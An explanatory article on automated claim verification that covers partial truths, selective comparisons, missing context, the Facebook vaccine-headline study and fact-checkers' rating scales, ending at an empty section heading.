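# Why fully automated claim verification is hard to deploy: partial truths, missing context and the cost of wrong fact-checks

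## How claims are checked, and what full automation would mean

Automated claim verification uses software to judge whether a public statement is true. The software, an automated verifier, takes a claim, retrieves evidence and returns a verdict. Computer scientists have worked on such systems for more than a decade, usually with the stated aim of helping journalists who check claims by hand and cannot keep up. Whether a verifier works is a separate question from whether its verdicts should go straight to readers. Between 2018 and 2021, before chatbots were checking claims for the public, several people close to fact-checking gave reasons why verdicts should not go straight to readers.

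### Fact-checks and the people who write them

A claim is a public statement of fact that evidence can support or undermine. A fact-check is a published article or note that sets out the evidence on a claim and reaches a conclusion, called the verdict. Newspapers and book publishers also check their own copy before printing it. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) calls this internal fact-checking, and uses "external" for checking what other people have already said.

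Their example of the external kind comes from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. In a 2020 presidential debate, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back nothing. PolitiFact rated the claim False. It put the gain at about 450,000 under Trump before the pandemic, and at 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. To check the claim, PolitiFact had to find figures for both presidencies, judge the sources and decide where to start counting. Such a check can take a professional several hours or days.

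The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries. Most fact-checking organisations are small. Of the 141 that answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, 60.3% were nonprofits and 34.8% were for-profit media.

Phoebe Arnold wrote *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020) for the British organisation Full Fact, using interviews with 19 fact-checking teams around the world, including Full Fact's own. Every team had at least one other editor review a draft for its evidence, logic and political balance. One team used up to six layers of editing, and another required approval from at least four editors. At Factnameh, which covers Iran, the reviewer sometimes plays a hostile reader whom the writer has to persuade.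 Most interviewees also thought it important to try to reach the person who made the claim, partly because the wording can be ambiguous.

### Four steps, and the software for each

Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, turned this routine into a computer science task with four steps: extract the statements to check, construct suitable questions, obtain the answers from relevant sources, and use them to reach a verdict. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, surveyed the software that researchers had built for each part of the work.

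Programs usually extract claims by ranking sentences. ClaimBuster, for example, scores each sentence of a debate or speech by how much it deserves checking, and the fact-checker starts with the highest-scoring ones. Its developers trained it on sentences that people had sorted into non-factual, factual but unimportant, and worth checking. Good training data are hard to find. Fact-checkers leave many worthwhile claims unchecked for lack of time, so, as Nakov and colleagues point out, a record of what they checked is an unreliable guide to what deserves checking.

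Before anyone researches a claim, software can also look for an existing fact-check of it. This saves a lot of work because people often repeat claims. Trump made one false claim more than 80 times. Matching programs compare a new statement with an archive such as PolitiFact's, and paraphrases are the hardest to match. Vlachos and Riedel considered this approach in 2014 and noted that it cannot help with new claims. Old verdicts can also become outdated, since a statement about infection rates may be wrong today and correct next week.

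Vlachos and Riedel considered question construction the new problem in the sequence, and one of their examples shows why it matters. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, said in 2013 that real household disposable income was rising. Fact-checkers at Channel 4, a British broadcaster, found that it had risen in the latest quarter on record but fallen by 0.1 per cent over the latest two. It was down in the latest four quarters compared with the four before, but up in 2012 compared with 2011. The fact-checkers called the claim half true. A program that checked only one of these periods would have found a clear answer, but a question about another period could have reversed it. Many later systems had no separate question step and searched for the names in the claim.

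A common design for the last two steps comes from FEVER, a 2018 research competition that used Wikipedia as its source of evidence. The program retrieves articles and picks out the sentences closest to the claim. A model trained in natural language inference (deciding whether one text follows from another) then predicts whether those sentences support the claim, refute it or do neither. Guo and colleagues prefer to call these verdicts "supported" and "refuted" rather than "true" and "false", because the software often does not assess the evidence itself. If the source is wrong, the verdict will be wrong too. They also want a verifier to justify its verdict, and they consider a list of retrieved passages a weak justification because it leaves out the reasoning that connects the passages to the verdict.

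### An easy claim: electricity demand in 2017

Nakov and colleagues give "In 2017, global electricity demand grew by 3%" as an example of a claim that software can verify. Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues had used it earlier in *Scrutinizer* (2020), working with the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose annual report runs to more than 600 pages. The agency's staff spent months checking 1,539 statistical claims in the 2018 edition by hand, with three experts on each claim.

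Extraction takes a little care here. In the original sentence, demand also grew more than for any other fuel besides solar thermal, and reached 22,200 terawatt-hours. Those are further claims, and each needs its own check. The question for the claim about growth is how far demand in 2017 exceeded demand in 2016. The evidence is one row of an IEA table, and the calculation is

growth = (demand in 2017 ÷ demand in 2016)^(1 ÷ (2017 − 2016)) − 1

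The exponent is 1 for a single year, so this is ordinary percentage growth. Over a longer span, the same formula gives the average annual rate. Scrutinizer, the system built by Karagiannis and colleagues, uses four classifiers to predict the table, the row, the years and the formula. It then tries the possible combinations to find one that returns 3%. When the researchers changed the claim to 2.5%, no query returned that figure, but one on the same subject returned 3%, which the system could offer as a correction.

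The verdict still depends on a threshold that users set. Scrutinizer accepts a stated number if its relative difference from the computed one falls below that threshold. The IEA's *Global Energy & CO2 Status Report 2017* (2018) put the growth in demand at 3.1%, so the original claim of 3% is off by about 3% in relative terms and the altered claim of 2.5% by about 19%. A threshold of 5% would pass the original and fail the altered version. A threshold of 1% would fail both, though few readers would want a fact-checker to reject 3% as a rounding of 3.1%.

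The claim is easy to check because its wording specifies the quantity, place, year and amount, and an official body publishes the figures in a consistent form. Few claims are this easy. "The COVID death rate is rising", another example from Nakov and colleagues, could refer to deaths among the whole population or among the infected, over any period and in any country. Karagiannis and colleagues had trouble with a sentence saying that the solar market "expanded aggressively", because no table gives a threshold for aggressive growth.

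Official data can also be unreliable. In January 2020, the Brazilian fact-checkers Aos Fatos looked into whether an actress was drawing a state pension. President Bolsonaro had reportedly appointed her culture secretary. Aos Fatos did not find her in a ministry database of recipients, but the database turned out to be incomplete, and they had to remove the article and apologise. Software that relied on the same database would have made the same mistake.

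Scrutinizer also relied on people, although Nakov and colleagues cite it to show that software can verify such a claim automatically. Its designers meant it for teams of human checkers. Experts confirmed the table, the row and the years before the system proposed its queries, and in a user study with IEA staff it cut checking time by about half. The designers acknowledged that when the system finds no matching query, the claim may be wrong, or the search may have missed the right query.

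### Who decides to publish

In fully automated verification, the verifier's verdict reaches the public before anyone has reviewed it. In assisted verification, the output goes to a human fact-checker, who decides what to publish. This distinction depends little on how much of the work the software does. A verifier could carry out all four steps and write the article too, and this would still be assisted verification if an editor read the result and could reject it.

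Matching falls between the two. Aos Fatos ran a bot called Fátima, which looked for tweets linking to false information and replied with a link to a fact-check. People had written and reviewed the fact-check, but software decided that it applied to the tweet. Little can go wrong when the software matches identical links, but when it matches loose paraphrases, it may attach a sound verdict to a claim that nobody has checked.

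### The argument of 2021

Nakov and colleagues discussed full automation in a short passage of their survey. Most of the nine authors were academic researchers, but the second, David Corney, worked at Full Fact. They acknowledged that automated verification could make fact-checkers faster and let them cover far more than they could by hand. They argued against full automation from four premises of different kinds.

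1. Many claims are partly correct, or correct but misleading without extra context, and readers need to understand them rather than receive a binary label. (Language)
2. Fact-checkers have an impact only if readers trust them, so they publish only after meticulous research and hold to strict standards, such as the International Fact-Checking Network's code. (Institutions)
3. Automated methods will make errors. (Accuracy)
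4. Publishing an incorrect fact-check could seriously damage the reputation of the organisation responsible. (Institutions)

They concluded that verifiers "may be more valuable as internal tools" that present the evidence, the reasoning and a conclusion before a human writes the article. They called the risk of error a major hurdle to adoption, but did not say it was impossible to overcome.

By itself, the premise about language is an argument against verdicts that allow only two values, not against automation, and Vlachos and Riedel had already proposed a graded scale for software in 2014. It becomes an objection to automated verdicts only if software is also bad at noticing what a claim leaves out, which is a question of accuracy.

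The premise that verifiers will "inevitably be imperfect" is close to a truism. Human fact-checkers also make mistakes, as Aos Fatos did, and they go on publishing. It matters how often verifiers err, how badly, and compared with whom, but the passage gives no error rate that would change its conclusion. The survey is more specific elsewhere. It reports that verifiers were not accurate enough for automatic decisions, even on datasets researchers had built to test them, and that most public claims were more complex than the ones software could handle. One example is the claim that the COVID-19 vaccines had been developed too quickly and were still experimental, which might require a fact-checker to interview experts and work out how the claim was framed. Unlike the general premise about error, these statements describe the software of 2021 and can go out of date.

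The argument therefore depends mostly on its institutional premises, which make an ordinary error rate a reason not to publish. Because of these premises, it applies much more strongly to a publisher whose influence depends on a reputation for accuracy than to a technology company for which fact-checking is a sideline.

### Where the doubts came from

Lucas Graves had already reached this conclusion in 2018 in *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, a factsheet for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism based on recent research and interviews with fact-checkers and computer scientists. He found progress on a narrow range of simple factual claims, but much of fact-checkers' work required judgement and a sensitivity to context that he considered far out of reach for full automation. He expected the systems to need human supervision for the foreseeable future,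 and saw their promise in helping fact-checkers find claims, investigate them and deliver their conclusions.

Arnold's interviews for Full Fact, from February and March 2020, are the direct source for the survey's account of what fact-checkers want. Nakov and colleagues give the sample as 24 organisations in 50 countries, but Arnold lists 19 interviewees. Opinions varied widely, partly because interviewees meant different things by "automated fact checking". Some took it to mean testing which parts of the job a machine could do accurately, while others pictured a robot doing the whole job at once. One interviewee called it the future, and another could not imagine a world with it. They agreed only that machines would not replace human fact-checkers any time soon. The Greek organisation Ellinika Hoaxes pointed out that machines could not recognise satire or opinion, and insisted that a human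 see every fact-check before publication. Full Fact's own prototype for checking simple numerical claims worked in a small fraction of cases.

These documents are less independent than they look. Arnold cites Graves, the survey cites Arnold, and Corney was a colleague of the people who produced the Full Fact report. They are probably best read as one body of professional opinion, restated over three years. These interviews are good evidence of what fact-checkers would accept, but weaker evidence of what software could do, even at the time.

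In February 2026, 73% of the organisations that responded to the International Fact-Checking Network's survey expected AI to play a supporting role in their work over the next three years. Only 5.8% expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9% in the previous survey.

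## How a statement can be accurate and still mislead

Nakov and colleagues based part of their argument on claims that are partially correct, or correct but misleading without extra context. These descriptions cover at least four different problems. One part of a composite claim may be false while the rest is true. An ambiguous claim may be true on one reading and false on another. A speaker may choose the one comparison that suits them. Sometimes every word is accurate, yet the audience comes away believing something untrue. Software handles some of these problems much better than others, so it helps to consider them separately, although many real claims have several at once.

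### Composite claims

*Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews held in late 2021 with eight people at Full Fact and a mainstream British news organisation. One fact-checker had just written about a television show on which two people urged viewers to get vaccinated, saying that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated. The real figure was about 36%, but the fact-checker thought their basic point was right because vaccination did substantially reduce the chance of going to hospital.

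A verifier that splits the statement can mark the advice as supported and the figure as refuted, but it then has to work out how much the figure matters. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes a classification model in which a claim is substantively false or misleading if its inaccurate elements are key to the understanding it creates. The claim is only narrowly inaccurate if those elements are immaterial, or so slightly wrong that a correct version would leave much the same impression. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle the television case, because the effect of the error depends on what the viewer took away. Someone who took away "get vaccinated" loses nothing when the number is corrected, while someone who concluded that vaccinated people hardly ever end up in hospital was badly misinformed.

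Sometimes the false or doubtful part is only a connecting phrase. *Beware of deception* (2023), a paper on detecting half-truths, reproduces a PolitiFact check of a television ad by the Florida Democratic Party. According to the ad, Republican politician Rick Scott "cut education to pay for even more tax breaks" for big corporations. PolitiFact rated this half true and found the causal link between the education cuts and the tax cuts less clear than the ad suggested. A program could split the sentence into a claim about education and a claim about tax, and find evidence for both, without checking whether the education cuts paid for the tax breaks, which is most of the accusation.

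### Ambiguous claims

Nakov and colleagues give the example "The COVID death rate is rising", which can refer to mortality (deaths per head of population) or fatality (deaths per infection). The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in a country of a million people, 1,000 catch the disease in one month and 20 of them die. The next month, 3,000 catch it and 30 die. Mortality has risen from 20 to 30 per million, while fatality has fallen from 2% to 1%. The sentence also doesn't specify a period or place, so it can be read as dozens of checkable claims, some true and some false.

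Nakov and colleagues recommend using context to discard unlikely readings of a claim and then checking the rest, which they admit would slow fact-checkers down. Procter and colleagues recorded how one fact-checker used context to choose a reading. A well-known author had written in a British weekly that the vaccines can't stop coronavirus spreading. This could mean that vaccination doesn't prevent every infection, which is true, or that it makes no difference to the spread, which is false. The fact-checker went back to the article, saw that the author was using data to argue that vaccination had no effect on spread, and checked that reading.

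Much of this difficulty arises because researchers give the verifier a single sentence without the article it came from. Developers could supply the whole article, and current language models can read it. Ambiguity remains a hard problem only where the context leaves two readings open, and a human fact-checker can't resolve it there either. The verdict should then be conditional, as in "true if the speaker meant mortality, false if they meant fatality."

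### Selective comparisons

In a 2007 debate between Republican presidential candidates, Rudy Giuliani claimed that adoptions in New York City "went up 65 to 70 percent" when he was mayor. The American site FactCheck.org found that the figure is correct if one compares 1990–1995 with 1996–2001. But Giuliani took office in 1994, so the "before" period includes two of his own years. The six-year totals also don't show that adoptions had begun to slow in 1998. Comparing the rates at the beginning and end of his tenure gives a rise of only 17%.

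Wu, Agarwal and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Computational Fact-Checking*, turned this kind of objection into a calculation. They treat a claim as a database query with parameters. For Giuliani's claim, the query divides total adoptions in a later period by total adoptions in an earlier one. Its three parameters are the length of the periods, the year in which the later one ends, and the distance between them. Giuliani compared two six-year periods, the later one ending in 2001 and starting six years after the earlier one, which gives a ratio of 1.665, a rise of about 67%. An ordinary verifier would run only that query and get the stated answer, whereas Wu and colleagues change the parameters to see how the answer changes.

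They need two further ingredients. One is a measure of how strong each new result is beside the original:

strength = (new ratio ÷ claimed ratio) − 1

The software scores each new comparison in two ways. The first score is negative if the comparison weakens the claim. The second is a weight for how sensible the comparison is, so that comparisons nobody should care about, such as those using thirteen-year periods or data from the 1970s, count for less. The weight is higher when the periods have a natural length and when the comparison is close to the original one. Because New York mayors serve four-year terms, the researchers scored durations divisible by four about 2.7 times as high as other durations, and those divisible by eight about 7.4 times as high. The software then searches for the sensible comparisons that weaken the claim most.

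For Giuliani, the top result compared his first term (1994–1997) with his second (1998–2001) and showed that adoptions fell by 1%. Depending on the periods compared, the same records therefore show a rise of about 67%, a rise of 17% or a slight fall, and all three figures are correct.

Giuliani hadn't specified his periods, so the software had to work them out first. It searched for sensible pairs of periods that gave a rise of 65 to 70 per cent and found two. One was the comparison he had used. The other compared 1991–1994 with 1998–2001, which Wu and colleagues thought arguably more sensible because it uses four-year periods. So a claim that holds up under one reasonable change of dates may still fail under another.

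A voting statistic can depend on who is compared as well as on the dates chosen. A 2010 television ad claimed that Jim Marshall, a Democratic congressman from Georgia, voted the same way as Republican leaders 65 per cent of the time. The ad was a reply to an attack that tied him to the Democrat Nancy Pelosi with a similarly tailored figure of almost 90 per cent. The 65 per cent came from comparing Marshall with John Boehner, the Republican leader, on votes in 2010 alone. When the software moved the start of the period back to 2009, 2008 and 2007, agreement fell to 59.7, 57.4 and 53.6 per cent. The claim weakens further when Marshall is compared with Jim Clyburn, the Democratic whip, whose job was to keep his party in line. Clyburn had agreed with Boehner 44 per cent of the time since 2007. Many votes in Congress are not controversial, so a figure that sounds like disloyalty is not far above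 what a party loyalist would get.

Wu and colleagues combine all the comparisons into a single score, which they call robustness:

robustness = exp(−Σ weight × min(0, strength)²)

The sum runs over every comparison, and the weights add up to 1. Comparisons that strengthen the claim count as zero. A score of 1 means no alternative weakens the claim.

Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines*, use a simpler measure, which they call support:

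support = valid comparisons that satisfy the claim ÷ all valid comparisons

They tested it on a deliberately silly claim, that summers in the northern hemisphere are colder than winters. Some real data supports the claim. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, the average temperature was 66°F on 15 March 2012 and 58°F on 18 August. The researchers took weather records for 36 cities in the United States, Canada and Israel and compared winter days with summer days in the same city. The summer day was colder in fewer than 1.8% of the comparisons. The share was highest in Beersheba, at 10%, and was below 0.01% in Vancouver.

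Their test defined winter as 1 December to 1 March, so the Ann Arbor comparison, dated mid-March, would not have counted as valid. That makes no difference to a claim this absurd, but in a closer case, two weeks at the edge of the permitted date range could matter.

### A worked example

Suppose an official reports yearly counts of a crime as 100, 70, 84 and 90, and a politician says the crime is "up 29% since the second year". The claim is correct, since 90 ÷ 70 is about 1.286. But the crime is down 10% since the first year and up only 7% since the third.

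| Starting year | Count | Change to year 4 | Strength relative to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | down 10% | −0.30 |
| 2 | 70 | up 29% | 0 |
| 3 | 84 | up 7% | −0.17 |

Only one starting year in three gives a rise of 25% or more, so the support for a rise that large is 1/3. Asudeh and colleagues work with absolute differences, but the count is the same for percentages. With equal weights, robustness is exp(−(0.09 + 0 + 0.028) ÷ 3), or about 0.96.

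A robustness of 0.96 looks like a good score for a claim that one ordinary change of baseline reverses. The formula keeps the score high because counts can't be negative, so the strength of a claimed rise never drops below −1 and robustness never drops below about 0.37. The score can rank claims of the same type, but publishing 0.96 as though it meant "96% fair" would be a mistake. Support is easier to interpret, though it ignores how badly the other comparisons fail.

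The larger difficulty is deciding which comparisons are reasonable, which can't be determined from the four numbers alone. If a new police chief took over in the second year, that may be the only sensible starting point, and support is 1 out of 1. If a lockdown kept everyone at home in the second year, a fair analyst might leave that year out, and support becomes 0 out of 2. Someone who allows any pair of years, not just those ending in the fourth, gets 1 out of 6.

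Asudeh and colleagues leave the decision to a domain expert and say it isn't difficult for someone with the right knowledge. That is reasonable for the weather, but political claims seem a good deal harder because the two sides often disagree about the baseline itself. For instance, PolitiFact's count of manufacturing jobs under Obama left out the recession's losses, which a count from his inauguration would have included. Either starting date is defensible, so an expert who wrote one into the software would be deciding the verdict in advance.

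The calculation also depends on what people take the claim to mean. If they think it means only that the crime has risen, it is true for two of the three starting years, but if they think it means the crime has risen a lot, it is true for only one. If they think it means the streets are more dangerous than they used to be, the first year is probably the most relevant, and the crime has fallen since then.

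Computing time, by contrast, is hardly an obstacle, since the exact algorithm of Asudeh and colleagues took 46 seconds on ten million stock-market records. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Generalizations* later extended the approach to averages that hide large subgroups in which the opposite is true. *Finding Convincing Views to Endorse a Claim* (2024) adapts similar query changes for the reverse purpose, searching for views of the data that support a claim. It is meant to support claims that hold across natural subpopulations, but a campaign could presumably use a similar search to find a flattering baseline.

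### False implications

Asudeh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't catch misleading claims that use correct figures to tell a false story. One of their examples is Donald Trump taking credit, as president, for the absence of deaths in commercial airline crashes. There had been none during his presidency, but there had also been none since 2013, more than three years before he took office.

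A politician can convey the same thing without asserting it. "Since I took office, nobody has died in a commercial airline crash" doesn't mention causes, yet most listeners will think the speaker is claiming some of the credit. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative, which includes being truthful, relevant and as informative as the occasion requires. They fill in whatever makes the remark fit that assumption. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is open, or at least may be, because otherwise mentioning it would be pointless.

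If the passer-by knows that the garage is shut, he has misled the driver without saying anything false. He can also deny having said that it was open. Grice observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself, in this case by adding "but it's closed today". Similarly, a politician challenged about the airline remark can say that he never claimed to be the cause.

A common type of verifier checks whether the evidence entails the claim. Given the airline sentence, it would retrieve accident records, find no deaths since the inauguration and return "true" or "supported". More evidence would not help. The missing context, that nobody had died since 2013, corrects the false impression but also entails the literal claim, so the verifier would count it as further confirmation.

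Selective comparison also relies partly on implicature. Someone who announces a 29% rise since the second year implies that the second year is a fair starting point. Software can test that baseline by trying others, but it can test the airline remark only after putting the implied claim into words.

### Software that looks for what is missing

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a system that tries to detect accurate but misleading claims. Their example is an invented politician who boasts that joblessness is at a 50-year low and that this proves the government's economic policies work. A standard verifier finds the official rate of 3.5% and labels the claim true. It misses evidence that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and that many discouraged workers had dropped out of the count. The example is a slightly unfair test of literal verifiers, since the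 politician says outright that the policies are working. Without that statement, the policies' success would only be implied.

Their system, TRACER, reassesses a verdict from another verifier. It first sorts the evidence into sentences that the claim reflects and sentences that the speaker left out. A language model then states the claim's "intent", meaning the conclusion that the audience is likely to draw. Next, the system lists assumptions that the conclusion depends on, for instance that the new jobs are secure. For each assumption, it checks whether the conclusion would still hold if the assumption were false. If it wouldn't, the system searches the omitted sentences for any that bear on the assumption. The sentence about gig work would count as critical, but one about strong hiring in hotels and shops would not. If the critical evidence undermines the conclusion, TRACER can change "true"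 to "half-true" or "false".

Tang and colleagues tested this on 2,000 PolitiFact claims from 2020 to 2025, of which 93 were true, 406 half-true and 1,501 false. They added TRACER to two methods that prompt a language model to reason in steps. For half-true claims, they measured precision, the share of "half-true" verdicts that were right, and recall, the share of half-true claims that the system found.

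| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 45.0% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| Chain-of-thought with TRACER | 48.5% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| HiSS | 53.7% | 37.9% | 78.3% |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3% | 66.8% | 81.9% |

With HiSS, the system found about 271 of the 406 half-truths, up from 154, but it also wrongly labelled about 219 other claims half-true, up from 133. About four in nine of the claims it called half-true were therefore something else. The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because answering "false" every time would have scored 75% on this test.

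In one respect the task was easier than a newsroom's, because the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, with the paragraphs explaining the ruling removed. A journalist had already found the missing context, and the software only had to identify it as relevant. A verifier working on a new claim would have to think of looking for gig work. The test also provides little evidence of what audiences infer, because a language model extracted the reference statements of intent from PolitiFact's rulings, and two people checked a sample of 100.

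Tang and colleagues define a half-truth as an accurate claim that lacks critical context, but they put every claim that PolitiFact rated Mostly True or Half True in this category. The Rick Scott ad was rated Half True because of a doubtful causal link rather than missing context. A system can therefore score well on the category without distinguishing claims that omit context from claims with a weak or false part.

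Still, the result suggests that software can sometimes handle missing context. Language models found most of the half-truths when they were given the relevant facts and told to look for a misleading impression. Similarly, Albertson (2025) found in *Beyond Binary* that, for claims of mixed truth, a model given information about nuance and context was 15 percentage points more accurate than one that saw only the claims. Without the nuance, the model's decisions shifted towards the extremes.

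Other researchers have tried to find the omitted fact, usually by comparing a text with a fuller source. OmiGraph, the system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), compares a news item with other coverage and prompts a language model to infer what the writer omitted and why. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) goes further by stating the missing fact in a sentence, which an editor could presumably check more easily than a category label. Both methods depend on another source having reported the fact.

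*AbsenceBench* (2025) suggests one reason why the search is hard. It tests whether language models can detect omitted information, and the models of mid-2025 did poorly even though the test is simple. They did worse when less was missing, and much better when a placeholder marked each gap. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are probably out of date. The task is also much better defined than a fact-checker's, because there is a definite piece of text to find. The context missing from a political claim could be almost anything, and only some of it would change a reader's mind.

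### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Accurate news headlines can easily mislead because many people read nothing else. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) builds a benchmark for this problem that judges article previews against the full article. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand had already tried to measure how much harm such headlines do in a 2024 *Science* paper on COVID vaccines.

VaccineNation, a vaccine news site, describes a study that separately measured how many people see a piece of content and how much it changes what they intend to do. The researchers reasoned that content needs both to have a wide effect. In one experiment, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked, and answered questions before and after about their willingness to be vaccinated. A single piece of misinformation lowered that willingness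 by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect varied a lot between items, and falsity alone did not explain the variation.

The other experiment used 90 widely shared articles and 10,122 participants. Separate raters judged each headline for how surprising, plausible and familiar it was, which party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the suggested health effect consistently predicted a headline's effect on intentions. Once the researchers took that into account, whether a headline was false made no significant difference.

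The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 popular vaccine links on Facebook from January to March 2021. They combined these predictions with Facebook's data on views. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the vaccine links drew 2.7 billion views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged drew 8.7 million, or 0.3%. A *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article itself acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain.

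The flagged links did more damage per view but far less in total. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* (2024), a report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, says that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that this left up to three million Americans unvaccinated.

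The 46-fold gap multiplies measured views by predicted persuasion, and the outcome is whether people intended to get the injection, not whether they got it. Fact-checkers never examined most links, so unflagged ones may be inaccurate, and the flagged group included some that they had rated out of context. Facebook also pushed flagged links down in its feed, so fact-checking may be part of the reason so few people saw them. The study is therefore a poor guide to the effect those links would have had without fact-checking.

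Other experiments have found weaker effects. In the three reported in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022), a single exposure to true or false vaccine information made no significant difference to willingness to be vaccinated. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that the average effect on intentions is small. These findings are largely compatible with an effect of 1.5 points, which is small and takes a very large sample to detect. Allen, Watts and Rand get a large total by multiplying small effects by an enormous audience. If the true effect per view were half their estimate for both kinds of link, the total would halve and the ratio between them would stay the same.

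An automated verifier that checked only the literal claims would have passed the doctor headline, but Facebook's human fact-checkers hadn't flagged it either. It is hard to see what verdict they could have published at the time, because the doctor had died, the dates were right, and American health authorities were still investigating whether the death was connected to the vaccine.

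## Verdict labels: two, six or none

Facebook's fact-checkers did have a label that might have suited the headline about the doctor. According to Rappler, Facebook added a "missing context" rating in August 2020. PolitiFact has no such rating, so its staff would have had to place the headline somewhere between True and Pants on Fire. Many research systems can return only "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The available labels limit what readers can learn from a verdict, whether a person or a program picks the label.

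### The ratings fact-checkers use

A plain "true" or "false" is enough for some claims, such as an invented quotation. Most fact-checkers want finer distinctions. When the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs* looked at the practice, 70% of the world's 188 fact-checking outlets had a rating scale. PolitiFact has six ratings, which it defines roughly like this:

| Rating | Meaning |
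|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

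PolitiFact's scale combines accuracy with completeness, and its last step adds a judgement about absurdity. A claim with a wrong number and a claim with a missing fact can therefore both be rated Half True. The meaning of Half True has also changed. In 2007, PolitiFact defined it as an accurate statement that leaves out important details, which is close to how Tang and colleagues define a half-truth. The current definition requires only partial accuracy. PolitiFact also renamed Barely True to Mostly False, which moved the rating from the true side of the scale to the false side without changing its definition.

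Meta, Facebook's parent company, sorts claims partly by what is wrong with them. Meta's *How fact-checking works* lists six ratings: False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire and True. According to Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, "partly false" covers wrong numbers and dates, as well as lists that mix true and false claims. "Missing context" covers content that implies a false claim without stating it, such as a correlation presented to suggest a cause that fact-checkers can disprove.

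An earlier version of the scheme had a "mixture" rating, which Full Fact found too broad after its first six months in the programme in 2019. Its editor, Tom Phillips, also questioned the "true" rating, asking in *Facebook's content verification efforts still insufficient to fight false news* when it becomes misleading to apply it to something roughly right. The choice of rating matters to the person who posted the claim, too. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* explains that the company reduces the distribution of partly false posts but generally just adds a label to those missing context. Ryan notes that Meta ended the programme in the United States in early 2025.

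Other fact-checkers don't use ratings. Full Fact and the Italian site Pagella Politica write out their conclusions, and FactCheck.org has never adopted a scale. Daniel Dale of CNN told the Reynolds Journalism Institute that he prefers to write a summary for each claim. With a written conclusion, a fact-checker could correct the figure in the television claim about unvaccinated patients and still say that the basic point was right, which no single label allows.

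But a written conclusion is harder to count, search and process. Full Fact's head of automated fact-checking told Buelow, in *Automation Plus Expert Journalism*, that the organisation partly solves this with ClaimReview, a markup format with separate fields for the claim, the conclusion and the rating. Ratings also have a commercial purpose. Glenn Kessler, who wrote *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column and rated claims from one to four Pinocchios, called ratings a "marketing gimmick" and said FactCheck.org wasn't trying to sell newspapers.

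### The labels verifiers learn from

Researchers who build verifiers usually need a fixed set of labels, because they score a program by how often it picks the right one. The FEVER dataset has three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. LIAR uses 12,836 real claims from PolitiFact and keeps PolitiFact's six ratings.

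AVeriTeC also uses real claims that professionals had already checked, and verifiers have to find the evidence on the web. It has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The fourth is an improvement for claims like Giuliani's adoption figure, which would otherwise count as supported, but it combines two different situations. Giuliani chose a flattering pair of periods from adoption records that don't conflict.

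Building a dataset from the work of several fact-checkers also requires translating between their rating scales. Guo and colleagues describe one dataset whose sources used from two to 27 labels, and its builders gave up on a common scale. The builders of another converted "mixture", "unproven" and "undetermined" into "not enough information". A program trained on that dataset learns to report a lack of evidence even for claims where a fact-checker had found plenty, some supporting the claim and some contradicting it.

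In *FACTors*, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) tried to include organisations that don't use ratings. They collected 118,112 fact-checks from 39 organisations and sorted the verdicts into true, partially true, false, misleading, unverifiable and other. For 72,309 fact-checks, the original verdict was a short label that the researchers could match to a category by hand. A language model labelled the remaining 45,803, and the researchers reviewed the 1,564 least certain labels. In a test on the hand-matched verdicts, the model was right 85% of the time. So where an organisation wrote its conclusion out in full, the supposedly human verdict in the dataset is often a model's prediction of what the fact-checker concluded.

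### One claim, with six ratings and with two

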